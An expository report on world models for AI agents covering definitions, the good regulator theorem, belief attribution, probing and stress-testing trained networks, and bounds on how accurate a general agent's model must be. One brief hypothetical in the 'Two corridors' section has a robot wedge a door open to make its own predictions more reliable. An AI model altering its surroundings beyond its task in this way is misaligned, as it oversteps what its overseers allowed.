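# World models for AI agents: what they are, how accurate they must be, and how building them can cause harm

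## What is a world model, and what does an agent use it for?

A world model is an agent's internal representation of how the world responds to its actions. The agent uses it to estimate the outcome of each possible action before it acts, and chooses based on those estimates. A chess program that looks several moves ahead uses the rules of chess as its world model, and a driver who brakes early on a wet road also relies on one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) connects the idea with the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that the human mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. In machine learning, the guide *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) credits the term to David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 2018 that an agent could learn a compressed simulator of its environment and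 plan with it.

### The basic vocabulary

An *agent* is any system that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its *environment* is everything that its actions affect or its observations come from. For a delivery robot that has to return to its charging dock in an office building, the environment includes the corridors, the doors and the people. Strictly speaking, it also includes the robot itself, since driving drains its battery and wears its wheels. The *state* is the condition of the environment at one moment, including where the robot is, which doors are open and how much charge remains. The robot rarely observes the whole state. Its camera shows one stretch of corridor, and it has to infer the rest from what it saw and did earlier. An *action* is one of the options open to the robot at a given moment, such as turning left, and its *goal* is to reach the dock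 using little time and energy. Researchers often express a goal as a *reward*, a number attached to each step, and the agent's task is to maximize the total.

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent acts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it as a mapping from the agent's history (its observations and actions so far) and its task to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. Unlike a route, a policy settles what the robot does wherever it is, including places it reaches by mistake. The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead over which a plan is judged. With a horizon of one step, the robot would compare only the immediate results of turning left and turning right, and could drive into a dead end that a longer horizon would have revealed. *Regret* is how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy would do in the same environment.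 It is usually a comparison of averages, so a robot that takes a good gamble and loses need not have any regret.

With these terms, the definition of a world model becomes more exact. Write P(s′ | s, a) for the *transition probability*, the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. These probabilities are facts about the environment. A world model supplies estimates of them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, count as a world model any approximation P̂ whose error stays within some bound ε:

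|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε

A model that predicts one step at a time is enough to make long plans, provided the state includes everything that affects what happens next. The agent feeds the predicted state back into the model with another action, and repeats. A *planner* is the procedure that does this for many candidate sequences of actions and picks the one with the best predicted result. The model itself only predicts consequences, so a robot heading to the dock and one heading to the lift can use the same model.

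Planning is the use of a world model that matters most in this report, but an agent can also use one to keep track of a state it cannot fully observe. Zhu describes the standard procedure, in which the agent alternates between using its transition probabilities to predict the state after its last action and using the next observation to correct that prediction. For example, a robot that rolls two metres forward in the dark can estimate its new position, then adjust the estimate when it detects a door frame. An agent can also generate imaginary experience from its model and practise on it to improve its policy, which saves time and, for a physical robot, reduces breakages.

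### Four things that share the name

The definition above is the usual one in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. Usage varies considerably elsewhere. The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition, and at least four different things are now called world models.

The predictor of transitions is the oldest of these in AI. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the "environment models" of control and reinforcement learning, whose purpose was to predict what was likely to happen if the agent took a given action in its current state, and how good that outcome would be.

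Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often use "world model" in a weaker sense, to mean a representation of the present state. Li and colleagues' main example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network converts camera images into a position on a simplified floor plan. They count that position as a world model even if no part of the network predicts where a left turn would take the robot, and they explicitly leave the effects of actions to future work. They also note that Ha and Schmidhuber's networks, which did much to popularise the term, do not necessarily contain a world model under this definition. Richens and colleagues make the same distinction but exclude representations of the state alone.

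A third usage comes from generative AI, where a world model is a system that produces realistic video or text. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), video models developed rapidly between 2023 and 2026, and OpenAI's video generator Sora prompted broad discussion of whether they can simulate the world. Some video models respond to actions. Google DeepMind's Genie, for example, inferred actions from unlabelled internet videos and generated two-dimensional game worlds that a user can play. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) also mentions text simulations of web interaction and social environments. Other generators only continue a clip. Zhu points out that a passive predictor like this averages over the actions that the people or robots in its data took, which limits its use for choosing between actions.

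The remaining usage belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. The reference page *World model* describes an agent that starts with a class of possible worlds and revises their probabilities, roughly by Bayes' rule, as observations come in. The agent then holds a probability distribution over hypotheses, each of which may describe an entire universe with the agent inside it. The best-known extreme case is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. Such a distribution can serve as a transition predictor, since the agent can average its hypotheses' predictions for each action. It also records how far the hypotheses disagree, which a single predictor may not.

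From here on, "world model" means whatever part of an agent predicts what would follow from each available action, regardless of its form. A video generator or a distribution over universes counts as a world model to the extent that it predicts this.

### Why the ambiguity causes disputes

People collect evidence for one kind of world model and draw conclusions about another. Yu and colleagues surveyed how recent papers evaluate their models and found a "claim/evidence mismatch", in which papers informally use the realism of generated video to support claims about usefulness for control. A model can generate video well and still be a poor guide to action. A compact model may also support good planning without ever producing a recognisable image, though *World Models* notes that some would consider such a model not general enough to be called a world model.

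Predicting what usually happens is different from predicting what would happen if the agent intervened. In symbols, the first is P(future | history) and the second is P(future | history, do(action)), where "do" marks an action set from outside rather than one merely observed. Suppose that every recording of a robot in a certain corridor dates from days when staff had propped the door open. A model fitted to the recordings will predict that the robot arrives safely, and on similar days it will be right. But a robot that chooses the corridor on an ordinary day will meet a closed door. Checking how realistic the model's predicted images look would not reveal this error.

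Researchers still define "world model" in different ways. According to *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA focuses on generating video, whereas Danijar Hafner and colleagues, who developed the Dreamer agents, emphasise predicting what will happen given an action and prefer compressed representations to raw images. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reserves the term for compressed models of the physical world that can handle every type of sensory data, which would exclude a model of chess. *WorldFoundry* (2026) describes the lack of a shared definition as a fundamental obstacle and proposes its own. Agreement is unlikely soon, and may not be needed as long as each claim makes clear which kind of model it is about. Arguments about whether language models "have world models" often leave this unclear. One person may mean that the network's internal activity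 tracks the state of a board game, while another denies that the network can predict the consequences of its own actions, and they can both be right. Li and colleagues report seeing heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

### Planning on a model, or acting from a learned policy

An agent can also act without a planner. It can learn a policy directly, by imitating demonstrations or repeating actions that earned reward, and then act as a person does out of habit. Reinforcement learning researchers call methods that learn this way, without an explicit model, *model-free*.

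A learned policy is fast because it maps the current situation straight to an action, whereas a planner may have to simulate many futures before it acts. But a policy copied from demonstrations has, as Zhu notes, no built-in way to improve on the demonstrator. Small mistakes can also lead the agent into situations that its training barely covered. A planner can evaluate actions that nobody has demonstrated, but it depends on the accuracy of its model, particularly when its plans lead to unfamiliar situations. A common precaution is to carry out only the first action of a plan, observe the result and plan again. Many systems combine the two approaches by using a model to train a policy, which then acts without further planning.

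The best-known case against models comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Richens and colleagues cite his 1991 essay "Intelligence without representation" for the proposal that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour can arise from a continuous loop of perception and action without explicit representations. Brooks had already argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so "the trick is to sense it appropriately and often enough". His robot Allen avoided obstacles this way. It treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and it moved in the direction of the summed forces. A separate reflex stopped it if something was directly ahead, and further layers made it wander and head for distant places. Two smaller robots, Tom and Jerry, ran a similar three-layer program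 on a single chip with 256 logic gates.

These machines show that an agent can do a lot without prediction, but some decisions depend on facts that no sensor can yet detect, such as whether a door around the corner will open. Brooks was mainly arguing against the complete, central model that earlier robots were designed to maintain, and he accepted that a robot might use partial representations for particular tasks. Richens and colleagues write that the success of model-free agents across many tasks has largely supported his view, but that such agents may also learn implicit models. They also prove that an agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must have a transition model encoded in its policy, so the two approaches differ less sharply than they appear to.

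### Two corridors

A small calculation shows what a model contributes to a decision and when its errors matter. The delivery robot gets 10 points for reaching its dock. It can take a short corridor, which loses it 1 point and gets it there with probability p, or a long corridor, which loses it 3 points and always gets it there. If the short corridor fails, the robot's total is −1.

The long corridor is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and the short one is worth 10p − 1 on average, so the short one is better only if p is greater than 0.8.

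The robot's model has only an estimate of p, and its planner picks whichever corridor looks better on that estimate. If the estimate is 0.9, the short corridor appears to be worth 8, so the robot takes it. If the true probability is 0.82, the short corridor is really worth 7.2, which is still more than the other corridor's 7, so the robot chose correctly despite the error. If the true probability is 0.75, the short corridor is worth only 6.5, and the robot gives up an average of 0.5 per trip, which is called its regret. The other rows below are calculated the same way.

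| Model's estimate | True probability | Error | Corridor taken | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 | short | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | short | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.18 | short | 0 |
| 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.02 | short | 0.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 | long | 1.5 |

An error of 0.18 causes no loss here, while an error of 0.02 does. A loss occurs only when the estimate and the truth fall on opposite sides of 0.8, and it is ten times the distance between the true probability and 0.8. The threshold depends on the task rather than the corridor. If building work raised the cost of the long corridor from 3 to 5, the threshold would drop to 0.6, and the estimate of 0.9 against a truth of 0.75 would become harmless. A planner told of the new cost would adjust at once, whereas a robot with only a habit of taking the long corridor would need new experience to change it.

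Even this simple case leaves open what counts as a model and how accurate one must be. A robot that always takes the short corridor behaves exactly like one that has computed a value of 8 for it, so its behaviour on this one task cannot show whether it contains any estimate of p. The required accuracy is hard to determine because the size of an error is a poor guide to how much it harms the agent's performance, and because a realistic environment has a great many thresholds whose positions nobody knows in advance.

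The last row of the table raises the third question, which is what an agent may do to improve its model. A robot with an estimate of 0.70 always takes the long corridor, so it never makes the observations that would correct its estimate. It could try the short corridor as an experiment, with an expected loss of 1 per attempt by its own estimate. It could also wedge the short corridor's door open, which would make its predictions about the corridor more reliable by changing the building.

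## When does an agent count as having a model of its world?

A robot's behaviour on one task cannot show whether the robot has an estimate of its world or only a habit, so telling the two apart requires a criterion for having a model. Researchers have proposed criteria based on the structure of an agent's internal states, its success, the consistency of its choices, and measurements of trained networks, but each criterion misclassifies some agents.

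### Matching the structure of the world

One natural proposal is that a model has the same structure as the thing it models. Let T(s, a) be the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and let T̂ be the model's own rule for predicting the next state. A map h translates each state of the world into a state of the model. The structures correspond if

h(T(s, a)) = T̂(h(s), a) for every state s and action a.

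On the left, the world changes and h then translates the result into the model's terms, while on the right, h translates first and the model then predicts. Mathematicians call a map that satisfies this condition a *homomorphism*. If it also pairs the states one to one, so that the model leaves nothing out, it is an *isomorphism*.

Suppose the delivery robot has only three possible states. It is in a lit corridor, in a dark corridor, or at its dock, which is always dark. A timer switches the corridor lights at every step.

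| State | Next state after "drive" | Next state after "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Lit corridor | dock | dark corridor |
| Dark corridor | dock | lit corridor |
| Dock | dock | dock |

A model that ignores the lights has two states, "corridor" and "dock", and it satisfies the condition. If the robot waits in the lit corridor, it ends up in the dark corridor, which translates to "corridor", as the model predicts. A model that records only whether it is dark does not satisfy the condition, because it treats the dark corridor and the dock as the same state. Waiting in the dark corridor leads to light, while waiting in the dock leaves the robot in the dark, so no single prediction is right for both.

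A realistic agent can't be expected to have a model that corresponds exactly to its world, and the reference page *World model* recommends a definition that tolerates some error. If driving failed 4% of the time in the light and 5% in the dark, an exact model would have to keep the two corridor states separate. A model that merged them and predicted failure 4.5% of the time would be off by half a percentage point in each.

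A more serious difficulty is that almost anything counts as a model if the mapping is loose enough. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) moved by small steps from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a relief of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and then to a subway map that shows only the connections correctly. They found no natural boundary between models and non-models, and admitted that adjusting the definitions can make practically any assertion true.

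The formula above has a trivial solution. If h sends every state of the world to one model state that never changes, the two sides always agree, so a brick would count as a model of the weather. A wall clock can also pass as a model of the robot's trip if someone writes the map afterwards, pairing 9:01 with wherever the robot was at 9:01. Only someone who already knew the route could write that map, and it contains nothing about what would have happened if the robot had turned the other way. A useful criterion therefore has to fix the map in advance, cover actions the agent did not take, and keep the distinctions that matter to the agent's goal. Such a criterion would still count a correct floor plan as a model even if it were stored in a file the robot never opens.

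### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby, who worked in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), hoped to show that anything that successfully controls a system must have a model of it. They claimed that any regulator that is both maximally successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. If they were right, engineers would have to build models, and the brain would have to learn by forming them.

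In their setup, a system is in a random state S, a regulator responds with an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The entropy of an outcome is zero when the outcome is certain. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that minimizes this entropy chooses its action as a function of the system's state, R = h(S), with no randomness.

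The explainer *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states. The regulator produces outcome z₁ in two of them. In the third, it chooses with equal probability between an action that leads to z₁ and one that leads to z₃. Outcome z₁ then has probability 5/6 and z₃ has 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose the action leading to z₁, the entropy would be zero. The general proof likewise shows that whenever a regulator randomises between actions with different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more likely overall. In an optimal regulator, all the actions it might take in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can always take the same one without increasing the entropy.

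This result is correct, but it has little to do with models, because a constant is also a function of the state. If some action produces the same outcome whatever the system does, a regulator that always takes that action achieves zero entropy and passes the test without registering anything about the system. The outcome doesn't have to be desirable either. The explainer repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F. A comment on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* describes a regulator that does nothing while the streets fill with garbage, because intervening would make the result less predictable. Another reader replied that "good" here only ever meant keeping the outcome regular. That is a fair account of the paper, but it makes the claim in the title much less interesting.

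Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, also objects that Conant and Ashby's proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a device that merely copies its input would count as a model. His first repair gives the regulator only some data X about the system and has it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The best action then depends on the data only through the *posterior*, P(S | X), the probability of each system state given the data. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, extends the result to outcomes that depend partly on chance. But the result shows only that the regulator behaves like one that computes the posterior, and a regulator acting from habit might behave the same way.

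Wentworth's last step adds memory. The regulator sees X, stores a summary M, and later receives further information that settles which decision problem it faces. He assumes that it acts optimally and stores no more than it needs. He also assumes that the problems are varied enough for any two different posteriors to call for different actions in at least one of them. It follows that

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | x) = P(S | x′).

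The summary has to distinguish between data with different posteriors, because some problem requires the regulator to treat them differently. Storing any difference between data with the same posterior would waste memory, since they never need different treatment. The regulator must therefore store the posterior, in some encoding.

The two corridors show why variety matters. Suppose the robot inspects the short corridor in the morning and makes its deliveries later. If the costs never change, it only needs to remember whether p, the probability of getting through, is above 0.8, which takes one bit. If the cost c of the long corridor can be any number from 1 to 11, the threshold becomes 1.1 − c/10. Any two different estimates of p then fall on opposite sides of the threshold for some value of c, so the robot has to remember p itself.

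Real networks do not act optimally or use the least possible memory, so the proof does not apply to them directly. A commenter on the post suggested the weaker expectation that a network stores whatever information has mattered to its performance so far in training. That seems to me a plausible reading of the theorem, but the theorem does not establish it.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the slogan but change its meaning. They treat the agent and its environment as two machines that run in discrete steps, without chance. An observer chooses which joint states count as good, such as all those in which a room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The agent regulates successfully if there is a non-empty set K of good joint states that the pair never leaves once it is inside. When the agent is in internal state x, the observer can then credit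 it with the belief that the environment is in one of the states

B(x) = {y : (x, y) is in K}.

An observer can interpret a thermostat whose heater is on as believing that the room is at one of the temperatures that can occur with the heater running while regulation is working. Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs change as a reasoner's should. Suppose a person starts with B(x), the belief that the observer assigns to an agent in state x, then takes the agent's action and uses the next sensor reading to rule out possibilities. Every possibility that remains is included in the belief that the observer assigns to the agent's next state. That belief may include other possibilities too, which Virgo and colleagues interpret as forgetting.

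The theorem by Virgo and colleagues covers every successful regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that this model is trivial, and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They leave the question of how to measure triviality to later work. They also stress that the beliefs depend partly on the observer, who chose the good states and the set K, and that another observer could assign different beliefs.

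Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that definitions like Conant and Ashby's are so permissive that the theorems provide no evidence that agents need internal models. Thobani requires a model to make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and the agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour. The doorstop and the robot with the unopened floor plan meet neither condition.

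### Fitting beliefs to choices

Another approach infers beliefs from choices alone. Its best-known result is the representation theorem in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage imagined a person who can rank all possible bets, where a bet assigns an outcome to each state of the world. He proposed axioms for the ranking, one of which is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A person whose ranking obeys all the axioms ranks bets as if they assigned probabilities to the states and utilities to the outcomes, and maximised expected utility. If the states include how the world would respond to each action, the probabilities amount to a world model.

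But the theorem requires a ranking of an enormous number of bets, most of which nobody will ever offer. A policy gives only one choice per situation, and many different beliefs are consistent with that choice. A robot that takes the short corridor may estimate its chances at 0.9 and value the dock at 10 points, or estimate them at 0.5 and value the dock at 3 points. It would still choose the short corridor in the second case, because that corridor is worth 0.5 points and the long one is worth nothing.

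With so much freedom, an observer can account for even a random policy with beliefs that have no connection with the building. Suppose an engineer fills in a robot's policy by rolling dice to choose an action for each possible history. The observer can credit the robot with believing that the chosen action always earns a point and that every other action earns none. The policy is optimal under that belief. If the robot instead rolls the dice afresh at every step, the observer can credit it with believing that all actions are equally good, which makes every policy optimal.

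A wider set of choices would reveal that the robot was choosing at random. If it tossed a coin to choose between each pair of three options, its choices would form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, one time in four. With five options, its choices would form a consistent ranking only about 12% of the time. But Savage's axioms also exclude agents that predict well and choose slightly inconsistently. Richens and colleagues avoid such axioms because current agents do not satisfy them, and instead recover a model from an agent's success at many goals.

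### Evidence from inside trained networks

Researchers can examine a neural network's internal activity directly. One tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read some fact about the world from that activity. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move in transcripts of the board game Othello. The network never received a picture of the board, yet probes could recover the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When the researchers altered this activity to encode a different board, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board.

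The intervention matters more than the probe in this experiment, because a probe shows only that information is present, and the network may not use it. Probe results also depend on how the researcher describes the board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work on the Othello network in which describing pieces by colour gave different results from describing them as the current player's or the opponent's.

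Accurate next-step predictions are also weak evidence that an agent has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

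They designed two stricter tests. The *compression* test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. They applied both tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes under varied traffic, and some from random walks. The detour column below gives the share of each network's routes that were valid when each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by the legal turn the network ranked lowest.

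| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Shortest, varied traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes, the map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. The last row also limits what one can conclude from an incoherent map, because the random-walk network failed half of the compression tests and still succeeded every time when the chance of a detour was 10%. Its success rate fell to 51% when that chance was 75%.

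The same tests separated two Othello networks that the older measures had rated about equally. The network trained on synthetic games did well, but the one trained on championship games failed as soon as it had to continue from moves it would not have chosen. Language models showed a similar gap on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. That model is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current systems.

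Vafa and colleagues' 2025 study tested how a network applies what it has learned to a new task. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, and it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². Across five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, one of which was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

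This comparison is somewhat unfair because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the orbits gave the network little chance to learn it. But three of the five formulas also leave out distance, which the orbits do show. The network had apparently learned to continue orbits without learning anything that transferred to forces. In Othello, the same team found that networks tended to group together different boards that allow the same next moves. Such a network keeps only the information its training task requires, which is sensible for that task but a problem if the task changes.

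Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the 2024 tests depend on an arbitrary probability threshold for what a network "allows". They instead look for counterexamples by having an opponent play legal chess moves to provoke an illegal reply. They call a network *sound* if it always replies legally to a legal game. None of the 24 networks they tested, each with 86 million parameters, was sound. One network, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of trials when its opponent played the moves the network considered most likely. The figure rose to 67% against random moves and 97% against an opponent that chose moves to make an illegal reply as likely as possible.

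Another opponent chose moves to make the probe misread the board as badly as possible. It succeeded in only 54% of trials against the same network, less often than the random opponent. From results like this, Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board states their probes extract play no causal role in most of the networks' predictions. This seems to conflict with the Othello interventions, but Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, where little computation remains that could use a board state. Their probes could miss a representation that matters in earlier layers.

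### Which criterion to use

Which criterion to use depends on what someone wants to know. An engineer who builds a model by hand can check structural correspondence directly and learn which details are safe to merge. Wentworth's theorem helps predict which agents will need to store beliefs because they must prepare for many different decisions with limited memory. Virgo and colleagues' interpretation suits simple organisms and control systems, which may be usefully described as having beliefs even though nothing inside them resembles a map. Savage's axioms are most useful as a standard of consistency for people or machines that can answer questions about many bets.

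Probes and interventions can locate a representation in a trained network that someone may want to monitor or edit. Tests with detours, new tasks and hostile opponents are a better check before relying on the network in unfamiliar conditions, because two of the three Manhattan networks did well on next-turn and probe tests but broke down when detours became common. Tests under changed conditions also come closest to Thobani's requirement that the agent be able to use its predictions.

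## What does an agent's success reveal about the accuracy of its model?

Tests on trained networks can expose a bad model, but they do not quantify how accurate a successful agent's model has to be. Richens and colleagues do so for a simple class of environments. They prove that an agent able to achieve enough different goals has a transition model encoded in its policy, and that the model's error shrinks as the agent handles longer tasks or becomes more reliable. The proof holds for any architecture or training method. It also avoids the main weakness of the good regulator theorem, which is that a regulator can satisfy the theorem by always giving the same response.

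### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem assumes a finite environment with at least two actions, in which the agent sees the whole state and the transition probabilities never change. The agent must be able to reach any state from any other, so it can recover from any mistake. It receives a goal instead of a reward, and it never chooses actions at random.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals. For the delivery robot, "go to the post room, then pick up the parcel, then return to the dock" has depth 3. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A capable robot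 will look for the engineer if the repair is likely to fail.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its *failure rate*, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible policy on any goal of depth up to n:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best policy achieves the goal)

If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The failure rate δ therefore measures regret relative to the best policy's success rate, so a hard goal does not count against the agent if no policy could do better.

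### Reading probabilities from choices

Suppose the robot gets through the short corridor with probability p = 0.7, and an observer who does not know p wants to learn it from the robot's policy. The observer gives the robot a goal that involves entering the corridor ten times, returning to the entrance between attempts. The robot achieves the goal if it first turns left and then gets through at most k times, or if it first turns right and then gets through more than k times.

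The robot's first turn commits it to one alternative. After that, it cannot influence the count because the goal fixes what it does at the entrance, so it can only do well by picking the likelier alternative.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first turn | Turns allowed if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right | either |
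| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left | either |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left | left |

As the observer raises k, the best policy switches from right to left at k = 7, which is the median number of successes. Seven is the median only if p lies between about 0.65 and 0.74, so the observer can estimate p as 7/10. More attempts would narrow the range. The observer needs to know only the first turn the robot would take for each goal, and never has to watch it drive.

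A higher failure rate makes the switching point less precise. With δ = 0.5, the robot may choose the less likely alternative at k = 6 or k = 7, because that alternative still has more than half the other's chance of success. The first left turn can then come at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate from 0.6 to 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state yields a complete transition model.

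### How large the error can be

Let P be the true transition probability and P̂ the estimate. The theorem limits the transition error, which is the gap between them:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 50, the numerator is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, the denominator is 49 × 0.9 = 44.1, and the square root of their ratio is about 0.11. The other rows are calculated in the same way.

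| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 500 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 4,500 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.021 |

Each attempt at the corridor uses two sub-goals, one for entering it and one for the outcome, and the opening turn adds another. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21, and N attempts make a goal of depth 2N + 1. The bound is then √(P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ))). Apart from the factor 1 − δ, this is the standard error of a success rate estimated from N attempts. For a nearly perfect agent, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n.

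The third row shows that even an unreliable agent must have accurate information if its failure rate stays below 1 at great depth. The last row shows a weakness in the bound: the largest possible error is twice the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the bound. To guarantee an estimate within a tenth of the true value, the bound requires a depth of about 220 when P is 0.5 but about 22,000 when P is 0.01. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited horizons may never learn about rare transitions. The assumption that every state is reachable from every other also excludes some of the rare events that matter most, such as a fall that destroys the robot.

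### Agents that look only one step ahead

At depth 1 the denominator is zero, so the bound gives no information. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent whose goals all concern the next step can be optimal without a model, so this limit is not just a gap in their method.

Suppose the robot wants to be in the lobby at the next step. If turning left gets it there with probability 0.9 and turning right with probability 0.6, it should turn left. It should also turn left if the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. A list of the best action for each state and each one-step goal is enough to act perfectly on those goals. But every such list is compatible with any value of a given transition probability, because all the actions might have identical effects, in which case every choice would be optimal.

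The list gives some information because it ranks the actions for each goal, but this ranking only compares unknown probabilities with each other. The observer can measure p from the ten-attempt goals because they compare p with fixed numbers.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in a given state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering and repeated the training ten times for each amount of experience.

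They used simpler questions than the proof does, comparing a run of successes with a run of failures. If the chance of success, p, is 0.7, for example, three successes in a row (0.34) are more likely than one failure (0.30), but four in a row (0.24) are less likely. If a robot chooses the more likely outcome in both cases, its choices show that p is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities.

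| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals no matter how they were trained, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, but the method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities. The researchers also measured the greatest depth at which each agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04, and found that the error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that depth. A low average failure rate may therefore be enough for the method to work in practice, at least in small environments.

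Asking about goals deeper than 100 barely reduced the error, whereas more experience reduced it a great deal, probably because the remaining error was in the agents' own models. Each agent planned with an explicit model learned from its wandering, so deeper questions could only recover that model more exactly, including its mistakes. Richens and colleagues show that this is expected, because if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, rather than in the real environment, the same procedure recovers that model to within the same bound.

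These agents had explicit models from the start, so the experiment tests only the extraction method. It is not evidence that agents trained without a model acquire one.

### Information in a policy and knowledge in an agent

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, and that training one is at least as hard as learning how its environment works. This follows if "general" means a low failure rate on deep goals. But the theorem shows only that the policy contains information about the environment. As they acknowledge, it does not show that the agent plans with that information or, in any deeper sense, knows it.

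A huge lookup table that listed the right first turn for every either-or goal would satisfy the theorem. An observer could calculate the transition probabilities from it, although the table makes no predictions. An agent that used it would therefore not meet Thobani's requirement that a model's predictions be available to guide behaviour. The method can also miss an accurate model when poor planning leads the agent to choose badly. Probing the agent's internal activity could then reveal the model.

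The guarantee is also hard to use in practice because it depends on the agent's failure rate, which someone must first establish. An observer could have the robot carry out the test goals many times, but each run includes N attempts at the corridor, so the observer could learn p by counting how often the robot gets through. Extraction is more useful when there are other reasons to trust the agent's competence, or when someone can query the policy but cannot safely run it.

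### Agents that are competent only in places

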